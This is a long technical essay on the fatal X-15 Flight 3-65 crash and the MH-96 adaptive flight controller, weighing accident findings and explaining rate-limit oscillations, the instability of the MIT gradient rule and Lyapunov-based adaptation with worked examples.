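Barshi and colleagues concluded that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it. By the time Adams reported the lights, the engine's planned burn was over, and the aircraft would coast to the edge of space with or without an abort. Aborting would have meant giving up the experiments and using the remaining two minutes to prepare for re-entry. That would have relieved Adams of the wing rocking and the precise attitude hold, the two tasks during which the nose drifted away.

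### The 1968 accident board

NASA and the Air Force set up an accident board under NASA's Donald Bellman, which reported after two months. Film from the cockpit camera was critical to the investigation, and a search party found the cassette in the desert two weeks after the crash. The board could not easily explain how Adams had missed such a large change of heading when, in its view, his instruments were working accurately. It concluded that he had let the aircraft deviate through a combination of distraction, misreading his display and possible vertigo. The electrical disturbance had weakened the control system and added to his workload, and the MH-96 had then caused the break-up.

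The board's two main recommendations were to give ground controllers a heading indicator fed by telemetry and to have doctors screen future X-15 pilots for sensitivity to vertigo. NASA went further on the first and gave the control room a full attitude display, which also showed pitch, roll, angle of attack and sideslip. Neither recommendation dealt with the arcing probe, the needle with two meanings or the MH-96.

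There was some reason to suspect vertigo. According to the aviation-history page *The Crash of the X-15A-3*, Adams said after his third X-15 flight, in March 1967, that he had suffered vertigo during the climb. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* suggests that he may have played down how severe it was, since pilots did not want to be grounded. Yet he brought the aircraft home from that March flight, despite also losing cabin pressure and the readings from his inertial computer. His history makes vertigo possible on Flight 3-65 but does not show that it affected what he did.

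### NASA's later review

Nearly half a century after the crash, NASA investigated it again. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) describe it as the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. They wanted to determine how the aircraft's systems had failed, and how people and automatic equipment had interacted, so that new vehicles would not repeat the problem.

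Barshi and colleagues studied the human factors, working largely from the board's report. They agreed with the board that Adams had probably misread the needle, but traced the accident back to the arcing. Management had not required environmental testing, which checks equipment under flight-like conditions, for experiments it did not consider critical to the flight. The probe was one of these experiments, although its wiring allowed it to disturb critical systems.

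NASA had already had a warning in June 1967, when another experiment, in the first X-15, probably arced and shut down both of that aircraft's power units in mid-climb. The pilot, Knight, landed on a dry lake without electrical power. Engineers then moved two experiments to a secondary circuit that would disconnect if a generator failed. This protected the aircraft against a complete loss of power, but an arcing experiment could still put noise into the electrical system.

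Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation had degraded Adams's flying during the boost or the experimental manoeuvres. The drift began in that period, and an overloaded pilot with intermittent rockets and failing instruments is enough to explain it. Their finding does not cover the spin, which could have disoriented anyone. They also doubted that Adams could have recognized his control problems at all, which is hard to reconcile with the board's view that his instruments were accurate. The two positions may concern different readings, since the heading on the attitude indicator could have been right while the computed speed and height were wrong.

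Barshi and colleagues still attributed some error to Adams. They judged that the final oscillation would probably not have occurred if he had disengaged the MH-96 when he took over the rockets by hand, 92 seconds before the oscillation began. Knight's June flight gives this some support, because he re-entered with no dampers working and found the aircraft loose but flyable. After the spin, Adams had seven seconds before the oscillation started and 17 more before the aircraft broke up.

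The board and the later review agree that the immediate cause of the break-up was the tail's oscillation, driven by the MH-96, which produced loads that destroyed the aircraft. The dynamic pressure at the time was about 1,300 pounds per square foot, well below the highest that the aircraft had withstood on an earlier flight.

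## Did the adaptive part of the controller cause the crash?

Popular accounts tend to give a short answer. *That Time an X-15 Rocket Plane Entered Hypersonic Spin at Mach 5* (The Aviationist, 2017), for example, says the adaptive system "caused the vehicle to begin oscillating" and the growing pitching motion led to the break-up. This explanation combines three claims that need different evidence: that the control system's oscillation destroyed the aircraft, that the gain changer failed to lower the gain as the air thickened, and that the adaptation itself made the control loop unstable. A fixed-gain controller can also oscillate, so proof that the oscillation broke the aircraft does not show that adaptation caused the oscillation.

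### Who holds which view

The accounts hardly differ on what destroyed the aircraft. Thompson and Welsh, who had the flight recordings, describe the two halves of the tail moving together in a sawtooth pattern, sweeping through 20 degrees at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second. One sweep at that speed takes 0.77 seconds and a full cycle about 1.5 seconds, so the tail would have gone through about eleven cycles in the 17 seconds between the start of the oscillation and the break-up.

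The sources differ slightly on how this overloaded the structure. Thompson and Welsh say the tail's movement started the pitching and kept it going. NASA's 1971 report says that saturation in one axis removed control in the other, and that the lack of damping let the motions left over from the spin persist until the forces were too great. Both could have happened, since the loads were sideways as well as vertical. The two accounts are not independent, because the NASA report refers readers to Thompson and Welsh for the details.

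Thompson and Welsh also say that the gain changer failed to lower the gain. They list several other features of the aircraft that contributed to the crash, and do not conclude that adaptation alone caused it.

The stronger claim, that the adaptation misbehaved, stems partly from the 1968 board's decision not to analyse the MH-96 in detail. Many researchers in adaptive control assumed afterwards that the adaptation had been at fault, and Åström's list of disasters reflects this view. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, offered a different explanation, that the adaptive gains could not compensate for a sudden loss of tail effectiveness. However, the actuator model it describes limits only how far the tail can move, not how fast. In 2014 Dennehy and colleagues still listed the failure modes of the adaptive system among the "lingering questions"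 about the accident.

Jeb Orr, a flight control engineer, reached a different conclusion in a 2017 paper in the *Journal of Aircraft*. He found that the dynamics of the adaptation were not a causal factor and traced the oscillation to a hidden error in the design of the filters that protected the controller from structural vibration.

### Why the gain was at its maximum

Thompson and Welsh published the recording of the pitch gain, which they considered representative of roll and yaw. The recording shows two opposite errors on the same flight.

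While the probe was arcing, the noise held the gains down, which kept the automatic control rockets off for almost the whole coast. They came back on briefly a few times, including just before each of Adams's planned manoeuvres, so the aircraft responded and he had no reason to suspect a fault. Thompson and Welsh believed the rockets would have resisted the change in heading if they had been working.

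The gain changer therefore contributed to the accident well before the final oscillation. Its sensitivity to noise would have been harmless if the designers had used a different signal to switch the rockets.

During the spin, the controller made the opposite error and raised all the gains to their maximum, because Adams's large commands and the aircraft's fast rotation masked the small oscillation that normally lowered them. About ten seconds into the spin, the controller also lost its yaw damping. A circuit meant to detect a broken gyroscope disconnected the yaw gyroscope once the yaw rate exceeded 20 degrees per second, and no light or instrument indicated this to the pilot.

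As the aircraft came out of the spin, the gain needed to fall quickly. Dydek and colleagues give a speed of Mach 4.7 for the start of the dive. At that speed and 118,000 feet, the dynamic pressure in a standard atmosphere is about 160 pounds per square foot. By the break-up it was about 1,300. If the critical gain varied inversely with dynamic pressure, it fell to roughly an eighth of its starting value in 24 seconds. According to Thompson and Welsh, commands from either the pilot or the system prevented the gain changer from reducing the pitch gain as it normally would have.

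The frequency of the oscillation may have made this worse. Each cycle lasted 1.5 seconds, which is probably slower than the servo oscillation that the gain changer was built to detect. The filter that reduced the effect of large, slow stick movements on the gain would have reduced the effect of a large, slow oscillation of the whole aircraft in much the same way. This is an inference from the published design, and the masking that Thompson and Welsh describe could have kept the gain high without this filtering.

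The recordings thus support the claim that the gain changer failed to lower the gain. They give much less support to the idea that changes in the gain destabilized the aircraft, because the gain was at its upper limit when the oscillation began. A controller with its gain fixed at that value would have behaved the same way at that moment.

### What a rate limit does to a correction

Orr's explanation depends on what happens when a controller commands a control surface to move faster than it can. Suppose the command swings smoothly between 15 degrees up and 15 degrees down once a second. It then changes at up to 2π × 15, or 94, degrees per second. A surface with a limit of 26 degrees per second cannot keep up, so it always moves at full speed, first one way and then the other.

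In half a second the surface covers 13 degrees, so it moves in a triangle wave that peaks at 6.5 degrees on either side of the centre, less than half the size of the command. It also lags behind the command, because it keeps rising as long as the command is above it and reverses only when the command has passed its own peak and dropped back to 6.5 degrees. Counting a full cycle as 360 degrees of phase, the lag is the angle whose cosine is 6.5/15, which is about 64 degrees, or 0.18 seconds.

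Small movements don't produce this lag. A command of 4 degrees either way at the same frequency never changes faster than about 25 degrees per second, so the surface follows it without reaching the limit. An engineer who tested the loop with only small inputs would not detect the problem.

### Describing functions

The usual test for a critical gain follows a sine wave around the loop, which works when each component is linear and so outputs another sine wave. A rate-limited control surface produces a triangle wave instead, so the test does not apply directly.

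A describing function gets round this by approximation. The engineer feeds a sine wave of a chosen size into the nonlinear component, keeps only the part of the output at the same frequency, and measures its size and delay relative to the input. These two numbers then represent the component in the ordinary test. For a linear component they depend only on frequency, but for a saturating one they also depend on the size of the input. The engineer can therefore estimate the size at which an oscillation would sustain itself, which is not possible with linear analysis.

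For a surface with maximum rate *R* and a command of size *A* at frequency *f*, the triangle wave has a peak of *T* = *R*/(4*f*). Once *A* is more than about 1.2 times *T*, the describing function has

size = (8/π²)(*T*/*A*), and lag = arccos(*T*/*A*).

In the example, *T* is 6.5 degrees and *A* is 15 degrees. The triangle wave's main sine component has a peak of 5.3 degrees, so the describing function has a size of 0.35. Its lag is 64 degrees. The approximation is good if the rest of the loop suppresses the triangle wave's other components. The largest of these has three times the frequency of the main component and a ninth of its size, and an aircraft's inertia reduces it further.

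The lag is dangerous in a pitch damper, for example, which deflects the tail to oppose the pitching motion. If the deflection is late by an angle φ, only the fraction cos φ of it still opposes the motion. At 90 degrees none of it does, and beyond 90 degrees the tail pushes the aircraft further in the direction it is already rotating. The following table assumes an oscillation of one cycle per second and that the filters and other components add 30 degrees of lag, a round number chosen for illustration.

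| Command to the tail | Lag from the rate limit | Total lag | Deflection opposing the motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±4° | 0° | 30° | 3.5° |
| ±8° | 36° | 66° | 2.2° |
| ±13° | 60° | 90° | 0° |
| ±15° | 64° | 94° | −0.4° |

The damper works well with small commands, but when they exceed 13 degrees it drives the oscillation instead of damping it. As the oscillation grows, so do the commands and the lag, and the damper drives the oscillation harder. A lightly damped aircraft itself responds nearly a quarter of a cycle late just above its natural frequency, which brings the total lag to the half cycle that the ordinary test requires.

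### Orr's analysis

Orr matched a simulation to the flight data and then analysed the loop with describing functions. He found the error in the structural filters, whose designers had not accounted for how the servo behaves under rate saturation.

The designers knew that the filters added lag and had compromised to limit it, settling on an acceptable 30 degrees in the table's terms. Orr argues that the servo could add much more lag during a large motion, and that the filters had already used up part of the loop's tolerance for lag. The error was latent because it had no effect until something pushed the servo to its limit.

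The other factor in Orr's account was a lightly damped pitching motion at high Mach number. An aircraft's natural damping removes energy from an oscillation, and it removes more as the oscillation grows. The push from a rate-limited tail has a maximum, equivalent in the example to about 2.6 degrees of deflection. The oscillation stops growing when the damping removes as much energy as the tail adds. If the damping is weak, the oscillation may have to become very large before that happens, and the structure may fail first.

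This explanation fits the recordings well. It accounts for the straight-line movement of the tail, the violent pitching, and the absence of any such break-up on the other 64 flights. It also explains the role of the spin, which left the aircraft with large motions to correct. A simulation matched to one flight is better at showing that a mechanism could have produced the recorded motion than at ruling out alternatives. However, Orr's model included the saturation that everyone who had examined the recordings considered central.

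The 2017 result also grew out of NASA's earlier review. Orr was the technical lead of that review, according to the notice for his lecture *NASA's First Hypersonic Research Aircraft*. In 2014, Orr and colleagues had already announced new conclusions about why the control system behaved abnormally, based on reconstructed flight data and simulation. The 2014 and 2017 findings therefore count as a single line of evidence.

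### Would a lower gain have prevented the oscillation?

The adaptive part of the controller probably caused the crash, although that does not settle whether adaptation was to blame. Thompson and Welsh discuss post-flight simulations of a gain reduction and note that Adams did not reduce the gain by hand. They suggest this was because he had no indication of a fault in the system, the aircraft was moving violently, and the acceleration may have prevented him.

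NASA's figures for the fixed-gain channels support the same conclusion. These channels were fixed at the MH-96's minimum gain, which was below the critical value at dynamic pressures up to 1,600 pounds per square foot. The aircraft broke up at about 1,300, so at minimum gain a small oscillation would have died away at any point in the dive.

The critical gain comes from linear analysis and does not account for rate saturation, which matters in large oscillations. In the example above, the damper begins to drive the motion when it commands more than 13 degrees of tail. At a gain of 0.5 degrees of tail for each degree per second, that takes a pitching rate of 26 degrees per second, compared with 130 at a gain of 0.1. The spin made three turns in about half a minute, an average of about 37 degrees per second, so an aircraft just leaving it could plausibly have exceeded the lower threshold but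 hardly the higher one. The gains and thresholds are not the X-15's actual figures, but they show how a lower gain protects the loop even though the error in the filters remains.

Barshi and colleagues list the MH-96's known tendency to enter limit cycles at or near maximum gain as one of the contributing factors. The two earlier losses of roll control support this, since they also occurred at maximum pitch gain. But the gain had also been too high during many ordinary re-entries that ended safely. As Orr's mechanism predicts, high gain made the loop vulnerable, but the oscillation also required a large enough disturbance.

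Barshi and colleagues judged that disengaging the MH-96 would probably have prevented the oscillation. This is less useful here, because disengaging it would have removed the gain changer, the filters and the feedback loop all at once. If the oscillation had then not appeared, that would have shown that the controller was necessary for it, but not which part of the controller was.

### Could a fixed-gain system have done the same?

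Rate limiting has caused violent oscillations in aircraft that had no gain changer. The X-15 had such an oscillation on its first flight, in June 1959, two and a half years before the MH-96 flew. Klyde later wrote a thesis chapter on predicting such limit cycles with describing functions, using the X-15 as the case study.

The space shuttle had similar trouble near touchdown on the last free flight of its landing tests. *Analysis of a longitudinal pilot-induced oscillation experienced on the approach and landing* examined how pilot inputs, rate limiting and time delays combined in that episode. The pilot moved the hand controller 20 degrees peak to peak at about half a cycle per second, enough to exceed the rate limit in pitch.

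These pilot-induced oscillations are good evidence that rate limiting can destabilize a loop without adaptation. They are weaker evidence about what the X-15's ordinary damper would have done after a spin, because a pilot supplied the feedback that an automatic damper supplied on Flight 3-65. The ordinary damper used the same limited actuators to move the same tail surfaces, which controlled both pitch and roll, and Taylor and Merrick had seen it go into limit cycles on the simulator. But neither of the other two X-15s ever spun at Mach 5, so no flight provides a direct comparison.

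A fixed-gain system with the MH-96's maximum gain and the same filters should have oscillated just as badly on coming out of the spin. But a designer who had to choose one gain for both thin and dense air would not have chosen one that high. The MH-96 could have such a high maximum only because the gain changer was supposed to lower the gain in time.

### How far the finding clears the gain changer

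Orr's finding and Thompson and Welsh's account conflict less than they appear to. Orr found that the oscillation was not caused by the dynamics of adaptation, meaning the ways a changing gain interacts with the aircraft's motion. These could have been dangerous if, for example, the gain had risen and fallen in step with the pitching. Thompson and Welsh's criticism is that the controller failed to adapt, because the gain stayed high when it should have fallen.

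The 2014 review by Barshi and colleagues, who worked with Orr, listed the design of the adaptive gain control as a contributing factor because it allowed a failure in the MH-96 to interfere with the pilot's ability to control the aircraft. This finding is consistent with the conclusion that the adaptation did not generate the instability.

Thompson and Welsh partly blamed the gain changer. In their view, the all-electric stick they favoured could have prevented saturation of the servos, and faster servos or separate surfaces for pitch and roll would also have avoided the problem. Engineers could have made any of these changes without altering the gain changer. But they wrote that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", because in theory it was supposed to work despite such practical compromises. That seems fair, because the controller did not handle the limits of its own hardware, even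 though the case for adaptation had been that it would handle what its designers did not know about the aircraft.

Orr's analysis refutes the strongest claim, that an unproven adaptation rule drove the X-15 unstable. A stability proof for that rule might not have saved the aircraft either. A proof that assumed the tail could move as fast as the controller commanded could have been correct and still left the same error in the filters. To find that error, the designers needed to calculate how the complete loop would behave with the servo at its limit, whether the gain was fixed or changing.

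## Why did the early gradient rule for adaptation go unstable?

The MIT rule can make a sound control loop unstable. The changing parameter and the aircraft's motion can interact to produce a growing oscillation even when every component works, no actuator is at its limit, and the reference model matches the aircraft exactly. The last flight of the third X-15 is a much poorer example of this kind of instability, and its MH-96 controller worked on a different principle from the MIT rule.

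### What the rule was for

Whitaker, Yamron and Kezer introduced their method in 1958 for aircraft whose response changed too much for fixed controller settings to work. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe it as an outer loop around an ordinary feedback controller. This controller, the inner loop, flew the aircraft, and the outer loop adjusted its parameters until the aircraft responded like a reference model.

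The early versions were more cumbersome than the rule that engineers now associate with MIT. Kezer, Osburn and Whitaker (1965) wrote in their patent, *Model reference adaptive control system*, that previous systems had used test pulses, samples of the error and in some cases a search for its minimum. These systems usually adjusted their parameters one at a time, and took two or three time constants of the aircraft's main response to adapt. The patent, filed in January 1962, describes a system that continuously adjusted all the parameters at once, using only the pilot's normal commands.

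### Deriving the rule for one unknown gain

Suppose the designers know everything about how an aircraft responds except its overall strength *k*. Let *G* stand for the known part of the response, and *Gr* for its output when the input is the command *r*. The controller multiplies the command by an adjustable number θ, giving *u* = θ*r*. If θ is constant, the aircraft's output is *y* = *k*θ*Gr*. The reference model has the same form with a chosen strength *k*ₘ, so its output is *y*ₘ = *k*ₘ*Gr*. The two outputs match when θ = *k*ₘ/*k*, but the designers cannot calculate this value because they do not know *k*.

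The controller can measure the error *e* = *y* − *y*ₘ. The MIT rule takes *e*²/2 as the cost and moves θ in the direction that reduces it. The slope of the cost is *e* times the rate at which *e* changes with θ. That rate is *kGr*, which equals (*k*/*k*ₘ)*y*ₘ. The ratio *k*/*k*ₘ is unknown but constant, so as long as the designers know its sign they can absorb it into a positive constant γ, called the adaptation gain. The rule becomes

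dθ/d*t* = −γ*e**y*ₘ.

If γ is 0.1, the model's output is 2 and the aircraft's is 2.5, then *e* is 0.5 and θ falls at 0.1 per second. If the pilot reverses the command, the outputs become −2 and −2.5. The error and *y*ₘ are now both negative, so θ still falls, as it should. A rule that used the error alone would raise θ in the second case.

Adjusting a feedback gain is harder because its effect on the error depends on the unknown aircraft. Åström works through a first-order process, d*y*/d*t* = −*ay* + *bu*, under the controller *u* = θ₁*r* − θ₂*y*. The effect of θ₁ on the error is the command filtered through a lag whose rate is *a* + *b*θ₂, but *a* and *b* are unknown. The usual solution is to use the model's rate instead, because the two rates will be equal once the parameters are right.

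Kezer and colleagues made the same substitution and acknowledged that it was poor when the parameters were far from their best values. They argued that the error would then be large, so the correction only needed the right sign. In Åström's example, the process has a rate of 1 before adaptation and the model has a rate of 2. The outputs of two such lags never differ by more than about 20 degrees of phase, so the substitution does little harm in that case.

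### The assumption that θ is constant

The derivation of the gradient rule treats the gain θ as constant, but the rule then changes θ. When θ is constant, multiplying the command by θ has the same effect as multiplying the aircraft's response by θ. This equivalence fails when θ changes, because the aircraft's present output depends on the values θ had over the preceding seconds. The rule therefore corrects the present value of θ using an error that reflects earlier values.

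Kezer and colleagues wrote that their equations were strictly valid only for constant coefficients, and that changing the parameters during a response introduced errors that depended on how fast the parameters changed. They relied on experience instead of a proof. The procedure gave correct results in their trials, even when the initial parameters made the system unstable.

Annaswamy and Fradkov describe how gradient methods were also spreading in pattern recognition at the time. A program adjusting a classifier's weights can immediately calculate how a change affects the error, but an aircraft takes time to respond, and the controller keeps adjusting θ before the effect appears in the aircraft's output.

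### A controller that passes small tests and fails large ones

A second-order example shows what the delay can do. Let the aircraft's response satisfy

*y*″ + *a*₁*y*′ + *a*₂*y* = *ku*,

where each prime marks a rate of change, *a*₁ sets the damping and *a*₂ sets the stiffness. In the notation engineers use for such systems, this is the plant *k*/(*s*² + *a*₁*s* + *a*₂). The model has the same form with *k*ₘ in place of *k*. The pilot applies a constant command *r* and the model settles at *y*ₘ = *k*ₘ*r*/*a*₂.

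Subtracting the model's equation from the aircraft's gives

*e*″ + *a*₁*e*′ + *a*₂*e* = (*k*θ − *k*ₘ)*r*.

Taking the rate of change of both sides leaves *kr* times dθ/d*t* on the right, and the MIT rule supplies dθ/d*t*. The result is

*e*‴ + *a*₁*e*″ + *a*₂*e*′ + γ*kr**y*ₘ*e* = 0.

This is a linear equation with constant coefficients, so the Routh–Hurwitz test applies to it. For an equation of this form with positive coefficients, the error dies away only if the product of the two middle coefficients exceeds the last one:

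*a*₁*a*₂ > γ*kr**y*ₘ.

With *a*₁, *a*₂, *k* and *k*ₘ equal to 1 and γ equal to 0.1, the model settles at *y*ₘ = *r* and the condition becomes 1 > 0.1*r*². The loop is therefore stable for commands below about 3.16 and unstable above that. The aircraft is stable by itself, and the correct value of θ is 1 for every command. The following table, calculated from the solutions of the equation, gives the ratio of each swing of the error to the swing one cycle earlier.

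| Command *r* | Each swing compared with the previous one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 84% |
| 4 | 193% |
| 5 | 319% |

If one unit of command represented 10 degrees of bank, the controller would settle slowly after a 30-degree command but oscillate more and more violently after a 40-degree command. Engineers who tested it with banks of 10 and 20 degrees would have found nothing wrong.

The size of the command matters because it enters the adaptation loop twice. When θ is off by a given amount, the resulting error is proportional to *r*, and the rule multiplies that error by *y*ₘ, which is also proportional to *r*. Doubling the command therefore quadruples the gain of the adaptation loop. At the stability limit, the error oscillates at one radian per second, or about 6.3 seconds per cycle. The aircraft's response lags by a quarter of a cycle at that frequency, and θ lags by another quarter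 because it accumulates past errors. With a total lag of half a cycle, corrections start to reinforce the oscillation.

Annaswamy and Fradkov link the rule's instability to phase lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameters. In this example, half of the lag comes from the aircraft, so faster electronics would not remove that half.

The limit also depends on *k*, which the controller was supposed to work without knowing. If the controls became four times as effective and nothing else changed, the largest safe command would halve to about 1.58. To choose a safe γ, a designer needs an upper limit on *k*, a lower limit on the damping and the largest command the pilot will give. A very small γ is safer but makes adaptation slow when commands are small. With γ at 0.1, θ approaches its correct value with a time constant of about 9 seconds for a command of 1, and nearly two minutes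 for a command of 0.3.

### Normalizing the rule

An obvious repair is to divide out the size of the signals. The normalized MIT rule is

dθ/d*t* = −γ*e**y*ₘ/(α + *y*ₘ²),

where α is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero when there is no command. For large commands the denominator grows as fast as the extra loop gain, so the two cancel. In the example above, the stability condition becomes 1 > γ*r*²/(α + *r*²), which holds for every constant command as long as γ is no more than 1. Small commands benefit too. With γ at 0.1 and α at 0.01, a command of 0.3 now corrects θ with a time constant of about 10 seconds. The disadvantage is that the same change makes θ ten times as sensitive to noise in the error at that command.

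Normalization is only a partial remedy, because the safe range of γ still depends on the aircraft. In general, the loop is stable for constant commands of every size only if γ is no more than *a*₁*k*ₘ/*k*, a limit that depends on the damping and the unknown strength *k*. If γ were 2 in the example, with α at 1, the loop would be unstable for commands above 1. The calculation also assumes a constant command and an exact model. Later adaptation rules still often kept a normalizing factor, and Annaswamy and Fradkov include one in their general form of these rules.

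Kezer and colleagues had already patented a variant that partly addresses the instability, though the patent presents it only as a way to simplify the hardware. They used only the sign of the quantity that multiplies the error, which a relay could supply. In the one-gain example, this means replacing *y*ₘ with +1 or −1, so the command enters the loop once instead of twice. The stability condition becomes *a*₁*a*₂ > γ*kr*, and with the same numbers the largest safe command rises from 3.16 to 10.

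### Commands that keep changing

Parks (1966), in *Liapunov redesign of model reference adaptive control systems*, noted that the MIT rule had become very popular because it gave engineers a ready-made recipe, though its basis was only heuristic. The resulting loops were generally very difficult to analyse, but work on quite simple systems showed that some inputs could make them unstable. This was more damaging than a poor choice of γ on one aircraft would have been, because the designer does not control the pilot's commands.

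A constant command is easier to analyze because it makes the equations linear with constant coefficients. A few years after Parks, D. J. G. James studied sinusoidal commands. These make the strength of the adaptation loop rise and fall during every cycle, so the Routh–Hurwitz test no longer applies.

In a 1989 paper, *Adaptive Control: A Perspective*, Åström maps which combinations of command frequency and adaptation gain are stable for a simple plant, a first-order lag with a time constant of one second. With a constant command, this plant is stable under the MIT rule at any adaptation gain, because it adds too little lag for the total around the loop to reach half a cycle. With a sinusoidal command, the boundary between stable and unstable settings is complicated, and a controller can be stable at one frequency and unstable at another. Every frequency is stable if the adaptation gain is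 low enough.

The instability again comes from changing θ too quickly. If the model is exact and θ is constant, the error is a fixed multiple of the model's output, so the rule pushes θ the right way throughout the cycle. This is nearly true if θ changes slowly. If θ changes a lot within one cycle, the error partly reflects older values of θ, and the product of the error and the model's output can have the wrong sign. Whether the resulting mistakes die out or build up depends on the timing of the swings in θ relative to those in the command.

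### When slow adaptation is safe

Averaging is a mathematical method that relies on the parameters changing more slowly than the aircraft's motion. If γ is small, θ barely changes during one cycle of the command. The engineer can treat θ as constant for that cycle, calculate the average of *ey*ₘ and use it to predict where θ will drift over many cycles. Iven Mareels, Brian Anderson and colleagues returned to the MIT rule in the 1980s and analysed it this way.

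Åström counts ten equations for a gradient method applied to a second-order plant with four unknown parameters: two for the plant, four for the parameters and four for the signals used to adjust them. Averaging leaves only the four parameter equations.

For one adjustable gain θ and a sinusoidal command, the averaged effect of the rule is proportional to cos φ, where φ is the phase difference between the outputs of the model and the real aircraft. The rule moves θ towards a steady value when φ is below 90 degrees, because the cosine is positive, and drives it away from that value when φ is above 90 degrees. Kezer and colleagues had proposed the same limit in their patent, where they expected a net adjustment in the right direction at every frequency for which the two outputs differed in phase by no more than 90 degrees.

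The averaged result tolerates some unmodelled dynamics, which are real behaviour that the design equations leave out. In one of Åström's examples, the designer models the plant as a one-second lag, but the real plant has a second lag of a sixteenth of a second. That extra lag always delays the output by less than 90 degrees, so the MIT rule is stable at every frequency if it adapts slowly enough. It can still settle on the wrong parameter, however. At 3.9 radians per second, θ settles at 1.059 instead of the correct value of 1. The error grows with frequency, and by the same formula θ would settle at 2 for a command of 16 radians per second.

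A pure delay of a sixteenth of a second would be worse, because its phase lag grows without limit as frequency rises, reaching 90 degrees at 4 cycles per second. If a command contains several frequencies, their effects on θ add, so a strong low-frequency component can outweigh a weak one above the frequency limit.

Averaging shows that a small enough γ is safe, but it does not by itself show how small γ must be. For the second-order example with a constant command *r*, it predicts that θ will converge for every command, with a time constant of 10/*r*² seconds. For a command of 1, the predicted time constant is 10 seconds, close to the exact figure of 9. For a command of 4, it is about 0.6 seconds, which is shorter than the 2 seconds the aircraft's own motion takes to decay by a similar proportion. The assumption that θ changes slowly therefore fails at this command, and the real loop is unstable.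 Åström notes that averaging often remains accurate at high adaptation gains, but this example shows that a designer cannot count on it.

### What the trials showed

The published trials of the rule were encouraging. Kezer and colleagues applied it to the roll control of a proposed type of supersonic airliner and calculated the aircraft's response at Mach 3.5 and 75,000 feet and at Mach 0.9 and 10,000 feet. The aircraft's time constant in roll differed by a factor of 7.5 between the two conditions. The controller adjusted the strength of the roll-angle loop and the amount of roll-rate feedback to match a model with a natural frequency of 1.2 radians per second and a damping ratio of 0.7.

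The controller started with badly chosen parameters in both conditions. At Mach 0.9, for example, the unadapted aircraft was sluggish. In each case the controller came close to the best settings while responding to the first command and made only small corrections afterwards. Over five flight conditions, from landing to supersonic cruise, the first parameter settled at values between 0.138 and 2.53, an eighteenfold range, while the error stayed about the same.

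Kezer and colleagues also checked the approximations behind the rule. They calculated the squared error over the 17 seconds after a step command for a range of fixed parameter values. The error where the approximate gradient reached zero was nearly the same as the true minimum error.

These results are good evidence that the rule could find suitable parameters in very different flight conditions. They are weaker evidence of stability, because the comparisons varied the flight condition but not the size of the command. In the second-order example, good adaptation at *r* = 1 did not show how the controller would behave at *r* = 4.

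There is much less evidence from flight. Åström's history records that test flights of MIT's system on the F-101A began in the summer of 1961 but gives no results. It also lists "empirical evidence of instability" as the stage between the rule's invention and its analysis, but does not specify whether the evidence came from aircraft or simulators.

No known crash is attributable to the MIT rule. The only crash in Åström's history is that of the X-15, which did not use the rule. The case against the rule therefore rests on analysis and on unspecified reports of instability. This evidence shows that good results with one set of commands did not make the rule safe with others, but not how often the rule went unstable in practice.

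According to Lindorff and Carroll's *Survey of Adaptive Control Using Liapunov Design*, the weakness of the early gradient designs was that they did not guarantee global asymptotic stability, the property that the error dies away whatever the starting conditions. Normalizing the gradient rule or slowing it down did not provide that guarantee. Parks proposed replacing it with a rule derived from a stability proof.

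## What did Lyapunov's method prove about adaptive controllers?

Engineers used Lyapunov's method to prove that a controller can adjust itself to an unknown aircraft without becoming unstable, whatever the pilot commands, as long as the aircraft satisfies certain assumptions. For the simplest aircraft models, the proof takes a few lines, and engineers had it by the mid-1960s. Extending it to general linear systems where only the output is measured took until about 1980.

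### An energy that never grows

In 1892, the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published his direct method, which can prove that a system is stable without solving its equations. An engineer looks for a quantity *V*, now called a Lyapunov function, that behaves like energy. It is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and grows without limit as the system moves away. If *V* never increases, its starting value limits how far the system can ever get from the target.

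A weight on a spring shows how this works. With unit mass and stiffness, its energy is *x*²/2 + *v*²/2, where *x* is the displacement and *v* the speed. Friction of strength *c* removes energy at the rate *cv*². The loss stops for an instant at each end of the swing, where *v* is zero, but the spring pulls the weight back and friction removes energy again, so the weight ends up at rest.

The energy of a spring comes from physics, but in adaptive control the designer has to make up a suitable *V*. The designer then derives the controller from the proof by choosing the adaptation rule that stops *V* from growing.

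### Deriving an adaptation rule

Take an aircraft that responds as a first-order lag, d*y*/d*t* = −*ay* + *k*θ*r*. Here *r* is the pilot's command, θ is the adjustable gain, *a* is positive, and *k* is positive but unknown. The reference model follows the same equation with the correct gain θ* in place of θ. Subtracting one from the other gives the equation for the error *e* = *y* − *y*ₘ:

d*e*/d*t* = −*ae* + *k*(θ − θ*)*r*.

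There are two things to drive to zero, the output error and the error in the gain, so *V* includes both:

*V* = *e*²/2 + (*k*/2γ)(θ − θ*)².

The controller can't calculate *V*, because it does not know *k* or θ*, but it never has to. Using the error equation, the rate of change of *V* is

d*V*/d*t* = −*ae*² + *k*(θ − θ*)(*er* + (1/γ)dθ/d*t*).

The first term always removes energy. The second could have either sign, and it contains the unknown θ*, but the designer can eliminate it by making the last bracket zero. That requires the rule

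dθ/d*t* = −γ*er*,

which leaves d*V*/d*t* = −*ae*². The command has dropped out, so *V* cannot grow for a command of any size or frequency.

For example, suppose *a* and *k* are 1, γ is 0.1, and θ starts at 0.5 when the correct value is 1. If the output error starts at zero, *V* starts at 1.25. The output error can then never exceed 1.58, and θ must stay between 0.5 and 1.5, even if the pilot's command is a hundred times larger.

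### Comparison with the gradient rule

For this aircraft the MIT rule is dθ/d*t* = −γ*ey*ₘ. The two rules differ only in that the Lyapunov rule multiplies the error by the command *r*, and the MIT rule multiplies it by the model's output *y*ₘ, which is the same command after a lag. Substituting the MIT rule into the equation for *V* gives

d*V*/d*t* = −*ae*² + *k*(θ − θ*)*e*(*r* − *y*ₘ).

The MIT rule leaves an extra term that the Lyapunov rule eliminates. Under a steady command, this term goes to zero if the model settles at the commanded value. But just after the pilot reverses the stick, *r* and *y*ₘ are far apart, and the term can add energy faster than −*ae*² removes it. Oscillating commands could therefore make the MIT rule unstable even on a first-order aircraft.

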